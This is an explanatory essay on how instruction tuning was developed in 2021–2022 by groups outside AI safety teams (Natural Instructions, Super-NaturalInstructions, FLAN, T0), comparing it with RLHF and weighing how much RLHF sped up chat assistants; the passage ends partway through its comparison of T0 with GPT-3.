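# Instruction Tuning Outside AI Safety Teams, 2021–2022, and What It Shows About Life Without RLHF

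## What is instruction tuning, and why does it matter who developed it?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow written instructions. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Researchers then train the model further on many tasks, each stated as an instruction in ordinary language and paired with a good answer, so that it can follow new instructions too. Groups at Google, the Allen Institute for AI (a nonprofit laboratory), several universities and BigScience (an open research collaboration) worked out the method in 2021 and 2022. Over the same period OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training its models to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers worried about the safety of advanced AI had developed that technique for language models. Instruction tuning is now the usual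 first stage in turning a base model into an assistant, and RLHF is one of several stages that can follow it.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of instruction tuning with the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. An instruction-tuned model answers "Paris."

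OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how two real models responded to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, produced four more requests in the same style, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human-written answers and human ratings, produced a sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it appeared "on a random webpage." InstructGPT's training included both supervised learning and RLHF, so the comparison shows the desired behavior but not which method is needed to produce it.

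### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To make a base model, researchers adjust the model's parameters θ (its internal numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) so that real text gets a high probability. In symbols, they minimize the loss

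$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

averaged over an enormous collection of documents, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. A request is just more text under this loss. If requests on the web tend to come in lists, then another request is a good continuation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example inputs paired with the outputs the researchers want. Let $x$ be an instruction together with whatever input it applies to, such as "Translate this sentence to Danish" and the sentence itself, and let $y$ be the target answer, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the instruction and input:

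$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

As Lambert points out, instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens don't count toward it. The model is therefore trained to produce answers but not requests.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the target answer to the question about France is the word "Paris" followed by a marker that ends the text. A base model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.02 right after the question mark, because another question is more likely to come next, and might then give the end marker 0.1. The whole answer has probability 0.002, and the loss is about 6.2. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.16. Training has mostly changed what kind of text the model predicts after a question, including where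 that text should stop, without adding any new geography.

By 2021, it was already usual practice to fine-tune a separate copy of a model for each task, which requires many training examples and a stored set of weights each time (Bosma and Wei, 2021, *Introducing FLAN*). The other option was to leave the base model unchanged and phrase the task as text to complete. To find out whether a film review was favorable, a user would write 'The review "best RomCom since Pretty Woman" is ___' and see whether the model filled the blank with "positive" or "negative." With instruction tuning, the user can simply ask the model to classify the review. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it trains one model on instructions for many different tasks, in the hope that the model will learn to follow instructions in general.

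Researchers test instruction-tuned models zero-shot, which means the model attempts a task from its description alone, with no solved examples in the prompt. The interesting tests use kinds of tasks that were absent from the training data. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who introduced Google's FLAN model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, considered their own base model so unsuited to plain instructions that they used GPT-3's specially crafted prompts for their baseline. The team used no RLHF, but it cared about users as well as benchmark scores, and hoped that instruction tuning would open large models to people without technical training.

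### What RLHF adds

RLHF for language models begins with supervised fine-tuning, then trains the model further using human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind InstructGPT. About 40 human contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then made comparisons by ranking between four and nine model outputs per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Training pushes $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ toward 1 whenever a contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Finally,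 the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, less a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Instruction tuning stops after the demonstrations, so it uses no comparisons, reward model or PPO.

The omitted steps give the model information that supervised fine-tuning doesn't. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one answer, token by token, and gives no credit for an equally good answer in other words. RLHF scores the whole response and also trains the model to avoid bad ones. Lambert, who has built RLHF systems, thinks this difference matters a great deal. He recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase.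 He thinks the evidence is clearly against that claim. But he is judging what makes the best model, and a model can be a useful assistant while falling well short of the best.

A lab that already had a large base model needed little extra computing power for either method. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9, or roughly 0.1% as much, and the reinforcement learning run took 60, or roughly 1.6%. Human data and the skill to keep the optimization stable were harder to get, and RLHF needs more of both.

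OpenAI concluded from its small training budget that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with clever prompts. If that is right, the base model already had the ability to explain the moon landing, and there may have been more than one way to bring it out.

### The historical question

The people who brought RLHF to language models had safety in mind. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recounts working on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw training on human evaluations as the simplest plausible approach to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He expected this approach to run into problems, and wanted it working so that he and others could study them and move on to more ambitious methods. Robotics and game-playing researchers had used learning from human ratings earlier, but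 Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI did much of the work of applying it to language models. In January 2022 OpenAI called InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to its product. That November it released ChatGPT, announcing that it had trained the model with RLHF, using InstructGPT's methods (OpenAI, 2022).

Safety researchers developed RLHF, and it went into the product that made AI assistants famous. People who worry about AI disagree about whether those researchers should be glad of that. Critics argue that RLHF hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making language models more useful and profitable. Defenders reply that it gave the field a working method to study and improve. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without RLHF.

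The counterfactual delay is how much later labs would have had models that follow instructions and hold a conversation if nobody had developed RLHF when they did. Google, the Allen Institute and BigScience matter here because they were training models to follow instructions by supervised learning alone. If they were on their way to the same behavior, the delay is short and the safety researchers' work made less difference, good or bad. If their method would have stalled short of a usable assistant, the delay could be long. Christiano leans toward a small effect because he thinks imitation learning works nearly as well, while a commenter on his post credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

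If assistants would have arrived only slightly later without RLHF, the criticism that RLHF sped up their arrival loses most of its force. Part of the defense of RLHF would still hold, because researchers learned things from building reward models and watching them go wrong that supervised instruction tuning would not have taught them, however good the resulting assistants were.

### Steerable models and chat-ready models

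"The same behavior" is too vague to date. It could refer to either of two milestones, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

A model is steerable if it usually attempts the task that a plain written instruction asks for. To test this, researchers can give the model instructions of the sort real people write, one at a time and with no solved examples, and have raters mark whether each output attempts the task. The model passes if it does so in a clear majority of cases. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors record nearly the same thing, using a yes-or-no label for whether an output failed to follow the correct instruction.

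A response counts as following an instruction if it attempts the task, even if it gets the answer wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt contains a short program and asks what a certain list in it is for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. InstructGPT produced an explanation, which counts even though the researchers concede it was not quite correct. They add that GPT-3 answers this particular question about half the time. Steerability therefore depends on how often a model attempts the task, and a base model can look steerable or hopeless depending on which output someone chooses to show.

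A chat-ready model is a steerable model that also handles open-ended requests over several turns, well enough and with few enough embarrassing failures that a developer can offer it to the public. The natural test is whether a developer has opened the model to the general public for free conversation and kept it open for months. ChatGPT passes, despite the confident errors and wordiness that OpenAI admitted to on the day of release. The result also depends on the company's willingness to take risks, since a cautious company may not release a good chatbot. For a model that never reached the public, the next best evidence is ratings of whole conversations, including whether any reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, another label that Ouyang and colleagues collected.

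A chat-ready model is steerable by definition, but evidence that a model is steerable is only weak evidence that it is chat-ready. In some respects the two conflict, because a model that does what people ask will also do it when they ask for something offensive. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, when told to be toxic, produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. A public chatbot has to refuse some instructions, and that must be taught separately.

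A model used by the public also has to handle silly questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. It attempted the task, but this is the kind of answer that ends up in a newspaper. A software developer can tolerate occasional failures by checking outputs and trying again, but the same failure rate produces a steady supply of such stories when millions of people use the model.

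The evidence from the instruction-tuning projects is narrower still. FLAN and T0 (BigScience's model) became known for their results on research datasets, most of them with short answers that a computer can score. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation, one request at a time. Good scores on these tests are reasonable evidence of steerability, at least for similar requests, but they provide almost no evidence of how a model behaves several turns into a rambling conversation.

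Even at one company, the milestones can be far apart. OpenAI deployed an early InstructGPT in January 2021 and released ChatGPT twenty-two months later. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the early InstructGPT versions were trained only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI added RLHF in between, but that cannot account for the whole gap, because other things changed too. ChatGPT had a stronger base model, from a series that finished training in early 2022, and was trained on new conversations in which, according to OpenAI, human trainers played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI also put it on a free website where anyone could try it.

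## How did Natural Instructions test whether models can follow written task definitions?

Natural Instructions is a dataset of language tasks, most of them paired with instructions that researchers had originally written for human workers. A team from Arizona State University, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in April 2021. The team trained a model on some of the tasks, then tested whether it could use written instructions to do tasks it had not been trained on. The experiment would have made little sense a few years earlier, because most language systems could not take an instruction as input.

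### One model for many tasks

In 2018 a typical language system was designed for one task. A system for sorting film reviews took in a review and returned a label, and it could not translate. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks as question answering, so that every example became a passage, a question and an answer. For translation the question was "What is the translation from English to German?", and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another the question ended with "Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" Since the question identified the task, one model could learn all ten.

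The model also lost little accuracy when the researchers replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry". It classified about 82% of a set of Amazon reviews correctly without having trained on any, but it had trained on film reviews, so the task was familiar.

Google's T5 model (2019) took the idea further by treating every task as text in and text out, with a short prefix such as "summarize:" to mark the task. This works for tasks in the training data, but a prefix is often little more than an arbitrary name, and a model can't work out what to do from a name it has never seen. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) dropped the prefixes and trained T5 on eight question-answering datasets in four formats, such as yes-or-no and multiple choice, so the model had to infer the format from the question itself. It roughly matched eight models trained on one dataset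 each, and did well on 12 datasets it hadn't trained on, though these were also question-answering datasets.

### Giving a model the crowdworker's instructions

Researchers who need thousands of labeled examples often hire crowdworkers through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The instructions have to be complete enough for a stranger to do the job. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave such instructions to a language model. They used GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, because they were still waiting for access to GPT-3.

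GPT-2 failed almost completely. It produced an acceptable set of questions about a Wikipedia paragraph 0.2% of the time. Its best result on the crowdworkers' tasks was 4.2%, for questions about news stories. The researchers then tried much simpler requests, such as writing the fourth word of a sentence. GPT-2 got 2% of these right, while a program that always answered "the" would have got 6.4%. The grading was also generous, since annotators ignored any nonsense that followed a valid answer.

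Many of the errors were what one would expect from a base model. Given some highlights from a news story, GPT-2 often wrote more highlights, and in other cases it continued the instructions. Efrat and Levy thought a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but they also seriously considered that text alone might be unable to teach a model to follow instructions.

A month later, Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Task Descriptions*, reported what happened when they did train a model on task descriptions. Their dataset, ZEST, has 1,251 descriptions in the form of questions about US presidents, dog breeds and national parks. One is "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Each applies to about 20 different passages, so a model has to do the task repeatedly and can't get by on one lucky answer. If $\mu_j$ is the model's score on task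 $j$ and $T$ is a passing mark, its competence over $M$ tasks is

$$C@T = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}(\mu_j \ge T),$$

which is simply the share of tasks it passes.

The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, passed 12% of the unseen tasks when the passing mark was 90%. This was a harsh test, since a human was estimated to pass only 42%. T5's average score was closer to the human's, at 56 against 74. Weller and colleagues had most of the elements of instruction tuning, but only for questions about passages in three subject areas. They considered doing well on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, from task descriptions alone to be "far beyond the current capabilities of today's models".

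### How Natural Instructions worked

*Natural-Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) took up Efrat and Levy's idea of using instructions written for crowdworkers, but rewrote them all to fit a common outline and split long jobs into smaller tasks. For example, the workers who built Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, had to write both questions and answers. *Natural-Instructions* made writing the question one task and answering it another.

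The outline, or schema, has these main parts:

- a title and a one-line prompt
- a definition, which explains the task in full
- things to avoid, and points to emphasize
- positive examples, which show an input, a good output and the reason it is good
- negative examples, which show a bad output, the reason it is bad and sometimes a way to fix it

One task definition asks for a question about how long an event lasts, based on a given sentence. The positive example turns a sentence about Jack playing basketball after school into "How long did Jack play basketball?" The negative example pairs the sentence "He spent two hours on his homework" with the question "How long did he do his homework?", which is a bad question because the sentence already contains the answer.

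The finished dataset had 61 tasks in six categories, with 193,000 instances, meaning inputs paired with correct outputs. An ordinary supervised model learns one task from such pairs, so it computes $M(x) = y$. Here the model also receives the instructions $I_t$ for task $t$:

$$M(I_t, x) = y.$$

The researchers trained on 49 tasks and tested on the other 12. The model had seen no instances of the held-out tasks, so it could learn what to do only from the instructions $I_t$ and any resemblance to its training tasks. The instructions included worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test.

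The model was BART-base, which has 140 million parameters and was small even by 2021 standards. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues trained another copy on the same tasks without the instructions.

### What ROUGE-L rewards

Some tasks call for a single word and others for a sentence, so the researchers needed one score for both. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a model's output matches a reference answer. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) as one of several ways to compare machine-written summaries with human ones.

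ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, allowing gaps. Let $L$ be the number of words in that sequence. Precision is $P = L/(\text{words in the output})$, recall is $R = L/(\text{words in the reference})$, and the usual score combines them as $F = 2PR/(P+R)$, often multiplied by 100.

ROUGE-L scores an output by the words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "How long did Jack play basketball?", the output "How long did Jack play chess?" shares five of its six words and scores 83, even though it asks about the wrong game. "For what length of time was he on the court?" is a good question but scores 0. Chatty answers also score low. If the reference is "Yes", then "Yes" scores 100 but "Yes, the passage mentions four major waterfalls" scores 25. A model does well on ROUGE-L by learning the form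 of the dataset's reference answers, which is part of following instructions but not quite what a user wants from an assistant.

### What the instructions added

On the 12 held-out tasks, BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. Mishra and colleagues call this a 19% gain, meaning 19 points. They also tried stricter ways of choosing the held-out tasks, and ran GPT-3 on the same tests:

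| Held out of training | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks from a random split | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| Every question-writing task | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Every task from one science dataset (QASC) | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only QASC question writing | 20 | 56 | 33 |

The random split is a fairly easy test because 19 of the 61 tasks come from a single dataset about time. A model might train on questions about how long events last and then be tested on questions about how often they happen. When the researchers held out every question-writing task, instructions still helped, but BART scored only 17.

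As expected, BART did better when it was told what the task was. Training on additional tasks also helped, but only if the model had the instructions. The definitions themselves mattered too, especially for classification, where adding the definition to a one-line prompt raised the score from 7 to 50. A model could get about 50 on an evenly balanced two-label task by learning to pick one of the permitted labels at random, so the gain may not reflect a large improvement in understanding. Even so, that model would be attempting the right task, which steerability requires.

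Negative examples did more harm than good. BART scored 35 without them and 32 with them.

### The comparison with GPT-3

BART's lead of 32 to 24 over GPT-3 on the random split attracted attention because GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger, but the lead depended on the negative examples in the instructions. When Mishra and colleagues removed them, GPT-3's score rose to 44, compared with BART's 35. BART had learned to handle the original layout during training, whereas GPT-3 first encountered it in the prompt. The researchers also left GPT-3's output limit at the default of 16 tokens, which may have lowered its score on longer answers.

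The larger model in this comparison was davinci-instruct, an early OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions. It scored 47 on the Quoref answering task, while the base model scored 13. The comparison was therefore between a small model tuned on research tasks and a huge one tuned on OpenAI's own data, and which did better depended on the layout of the prompt. The comparison between BART with and without instructions is much better evidence that instruction tuning works.

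Both models scored far below the estimated upper bound of 66. Mishra and colleagues got this figure by training a separate copy of BART on each task's own labeled data and averaging the scores. Instructions had raised BART's score by 19 points, a little over a third of the 53-point gap between its starting score and the upper bound.

### What it cost to build

Preparing a task took between 6 and 34 hours. Someone had to find a suitable dataset, contact its creators, fit their instructions to the schema, write any missing examples and extract the inputs and outputs. Extraction time varied the most, from half an hour to 24 hours.

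For 61 tasks, that comes to between 366 and 2,074 hours, or about two months to a year of full-time work for one person. BART-base also took little compute to train, so a university group with no large model of its own could have done the project. Mishra did the work as an intern at the Allen Institute.

The estimate excludes the cost of making the original datasets, which other researchers had already paid. This cost could be substantial; Weller and colleagues spent about $9,000 on annotation for ZEST alone. But the datasets and many of the instructions already existed by 2021, and any lab could have combined them. Instruction tuning therefore probably did not depend on RLHF or on any one company.

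### Super-NaturalInstructions

A year later, a larger group extended the collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022, *Super-NaturalInstructions*). They put out a public call on GitHub, and 88 people contributed, including students doing a class project. Other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then checked the English instructions for mistakes.

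At the earlier rate of 6 to 34 hours per task, a collection this size would take about 10,000 to 55,000 hours, or 5 to 27 years of full-time work. The true figure is probably toward the low end, because the group simplified the schema to make tasks easier to write. It still took a lot of human effort. Later in 2022, Self-Instruct avoided that effort by having a language model write the instructions.

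Wang and colleagues trained T5 on the new collection to produce Tk-Instruct. The largest English version had 11 billion parameters and trained in four hours on Google's specialized AI chips. The test was stricter than the random split of 2021. Its 119 English tasks came from 12 categories absent from the training data, and the researchers also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 tasks for training.

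| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a worked example | none | 28.5 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks (estimated upper bound) | 11 billion | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and closed roughly 70% of the gap between untuned T5 and the upper bound. Crowdworkers judged its answers at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases, so its score did not come just from matching words.

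Both models in this comparison had learned by supervised fine-tuning, on different data, so the result does not show a victory over RLHF. Wang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a product of reinforcement learning, but they queried an engine called text-davinci-001. OpenAI later listed that engine as trained with FeedME, its name for supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored highly.

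Tk-Instruct also had the advantage of a familiar format, since every prompt contained a definition and two worked examples, laid out as in its training data. T0, which BigScience had trained on much shorter prompts, did barely better than copying an example's answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect the difference in prompt style caused this. Most of the test tasks call for short answers, so a model that had learned to reply to people in full sentences would also score lower on ROUGE-L. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters judged responses to requests from OpenAI's own customers and preferred InstructGPT to models tuned on research datasets.

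An experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct better isolates what a written definition contributes. The researchers trained and tested versions of the model with different parts of the instructions. With only the dataset's name and the task category, the model scored 21.2. A definition more than doubled this to 45.0, and a definition with two worked examples raised it to 54.3. Most people who type a request into an assistant don't supply worked examples, so 45.0 is more relevant to steerability than the higher headline result.

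### What improved with scale

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, the number of instances per task and the size of the model. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by about the same number of points, up to the full set of 757. Scores rose in a similar way with model size, from small versions of T5 up to the 11-billion-parameter one.

Performance leveled off at 64 instances per task, or about 48,000 examples across 757 tasks, although the collection held some five million. Training on new kinds of tasks evidently helped the model more than training on additional instances of the same task.

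Training on more tasks could partly make up for a smaller model. T5-large, with under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128. This was good news for academic groups, which could collect tasks more easily than train giant models. But they were mostly collecting tasks that researchers had already turned into datasets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks lean heavily toward short responses. More tasks of that sort would not teach a model to write a long answer to an open-ended question.

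## How did FLAN and T0 train models to handle tasks they had not seen?

Natural Instructions supplied worked examples along with each task definition. Two larger projects, Google's FLAN in September 2021 and BigScience's T0 in October, left the examples out and tested whether a model could do an unfamiliar type of task from a sentence or two of instruction. Both teams made their training data by rewriting existing research datasets. They reached opposite conclusions about whether the method works on small models, and other researchers questioned whether the resulting models used the instructions at all.

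### From a dataset entry to a training pair

Wei and colleagues built FLAN, short for Finetuned Language Net, from 62 public datasets. They sorted these into 12 clusters by type of task, including translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks. Filling the blanks from a dataset entry produces an instruction and an answer.

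One cluster covers natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Here is an entry from CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, on its way to becoming a training pair:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw entry | Passage: someone talks about riding an exercise bike and adds, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." Statement: "she really enjoys it." Label: contradiction. |
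| Template | The passage, then "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", then the statement and a list of permitted answers |
| Finished input | The full passage, the question about whether she really enjoys it, and the options "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say" |
| Target answer | "No" |

FLAN formats each training example with a template chosen at random from the ten written for its dataset. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, so a dataset of labeled film reviews also yields requests to write a review. The model then trains on the resulting prompts and answers with ordinary supervised learning.

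GPT-3's prompt for the same kind of example reads like a quiz question, ending with "true, false, or neither? answer:". FLAN's wording is closer to what one person would ask another. When Wei and colleagues gave their untuned model such instructions, it scored near zero on most tasks that required writing. For example, when asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat."

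The list of permitted answers, which follows the word OPTIONS, fixes a scoring problem. Earlier researchers scored a yes-or-no question by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to "yes" or to "no". A model can fail this check while favoring the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the model gives 40% probability to "no" and 20% each to "yes", "correct" and "that's right". The model favors agreeing by 60% to 40%, but it is marked wrong because "no" has a higher probability than "yes". Listing the options steers the model toward the expected wording. It also makes the task easier than most real requests, because users rarely list the acceptable answers.

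### Holding out whole clusters

Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same task cluster, so a model trained on one set of film reviews could not be tested on another. FLAN is therefore a family of models, each trained without the type of task it was tested on, with one model for inference and another for translation. For the inference test, the team also removed the paraphrase datasets, which test whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, because the two tasks seemed too alike.

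Some overlap remained between the training data and the inference test. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, stayed in the training data because it belongs to the reading-comprehension cluster. One of FLAN's templates for BoolQ starts with "Can we conclude that" and offers "no" and "yes" as options, which is close to the CommitmentBank template above. A model could learn much of the inference format, and perhaps some of the skill, from such examples.

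BigScience drew the lines differently. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a single main model and held out four types of task at once:

- natural language inference
- coreference, such as working out who "he" is
- sentence completion
- word-sense disambiguation, or deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

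They chose inference partly because most people can do it without ever having practiced it as a task.

Unlike Google's team, the T0 team kept paraphrase datasets in training. They argued that paraphrases must imply each other, while inference only has to hold in one direction. One team member checked two inference datasets by hand and found that almost none of the statements that followed from a passage were paraphrases of it. The team also cites earlier work in which training on a paraphrase dataset first made a model worse at inference. This defense is reasonable, but the boundaries between tasks are still not sharp. The team concedes that some of its question-answering datasets may contain inference or coreference questions, and that checking every dataset for them was impractical.

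### What the training cost

FLAN's base model was LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Google had separately tuned LaMDA-PT for conversation to make the chatbot LaMDA.

The datasets varied greatly in size, so the FLAN team used at most 30,000 training examples from each and limited how often the large ones came up. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, the probability of drawing the next example from it is

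$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\, 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\, 3000)}.$$

CommitmentBank has 200 training examples. A dataset with 30,000 therefore came up 15 times as often, rather than 150 times.

Training ran for 30,000 steps, each covering 8,192 tokens:

$$30{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \approx 246 \text{ million tokens}.$$

FLAN's instruction tuning used about 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining. The run took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 2.3 petaflop/s-days, or roughly half the compute OpenAI used for the supervised stage of InstructGPT. Bosma and Wei called instruction tuning the dessert to pretraining's main course. The main expense was LaMDA-PT itself, and few organizations had a comparable model in 2021.

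### What FLAN gained

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The first count rose to 20 in a revision of the paper, after the team reran a trivia test on the same questions OpenAI had used. That count also depends on using the template that did best for each dataset on a small set of labeled examples, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

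GPT-3 differs from FLAN in size and pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its own base model shows the effect of tuning more clearly. FLAN's scores in this table are averages over templates. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | GPT-3, no examples |
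|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 71.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 |
| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 |

On film reviews, the base model scored no better than chance without examples in its prompt but got 92% right with a few, so it evidently had the ability already. After instruction tuning, a plain request worked as well as the examples had. The pattern was similar for French translation but not for Romanian, where examples still worked better than a plain request. These results fit OpenAI's view that tuning unlocks abilities the base model already has.

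FLAN did worse on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and coreference. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, instruction tuning lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning isn't useful where instructions are largely redundant. This matters little to someone who wants a steerable model, because those tests measure what a base model does without being steered.

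FLAN's failures on some simple requests were more worrying. It failed to return the second word of a sentence, much as GPT-2 had failed to return the fourth word in Efrat and Levy's tests. When the team asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Which parts of FLAN's training mattered

To find out what the gains depended on, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and added the other seven to the training data one by one. Average scores on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and were still rising at the seventh. Scores also improved, by almost 10% on average, when each training cluster had four datasets instead of one.

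The FLAN team wrote ten templates per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording, but found that one template worked nearly as well.

The gains might also have come from practicing many tasks rather than from the instructions. To check, the researchers trained one model on inputs and outputs without instructions, and another on inputs labeled only with the name of the task and dataset.

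| Training inputs | Test inputs | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions answered from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| No instructions | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

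FLAN's average is much higher than the others. Part of the gap in the middle two rows arises because those models had not seen instructions before the test. The last row avoids this problem, and FLAN still leads by eight points. The exception is inference, where the model trained on names did better than FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its score on CommitmentBank, whose test set has only 56 examples. The instructions helped, but we can't tell from the table whether the model understood them or they merely gave it more information than a name it had never seen.

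### T0 and the public pool of prompts

BigScience had outside volunteers write its templates. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the software the volunteers used. A contributor opened a dataset, wrote a template, and immediately saw it filled in with real entries. An inference template might read "If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}?", followed by a separator and the field that holds the answer. Other contributors reviewed each template before it joined the shared collection.

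Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries answered an open call for prompts. By the time of the T0 paper, they had written 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of nearly 12 per dataset, in a collection called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). The main T0 model trained on 39 of the datasets.

T0's organizers asked for varied prompts. A prompt could be long or odd, as long as it made sense to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. In one, the writer poses as an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. This prompt is closer to how people talk to assistants than FLAN's short questions are.

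The guidelines for writing T0's prompts allowed only the answer itself in the target text, so a contributor who wanted the phrase "The answer is" had to move it into the input. This made scoring easier, but it also trained the model to give terse answers. BigScience published some awkward outputs from T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets. T0++ answered just "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat, and again when asked whether vaccines cause autism. The team had excluded datasets with potentially harmful content from the training mix, which reduced one source of bad outputs but didn't teach the model to handle a question with a false premise.

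### How T0 compared with GPT-3

T0 started from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, Google's text-to-text model. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the output, while GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT are decoder-only models, which use a single network to process text from left to right. T5 had also learned in pretraining to fill in missing stretches of text rather than predict the next token, so BigScience used a copy with a further 100 billion tokens of next-token training.

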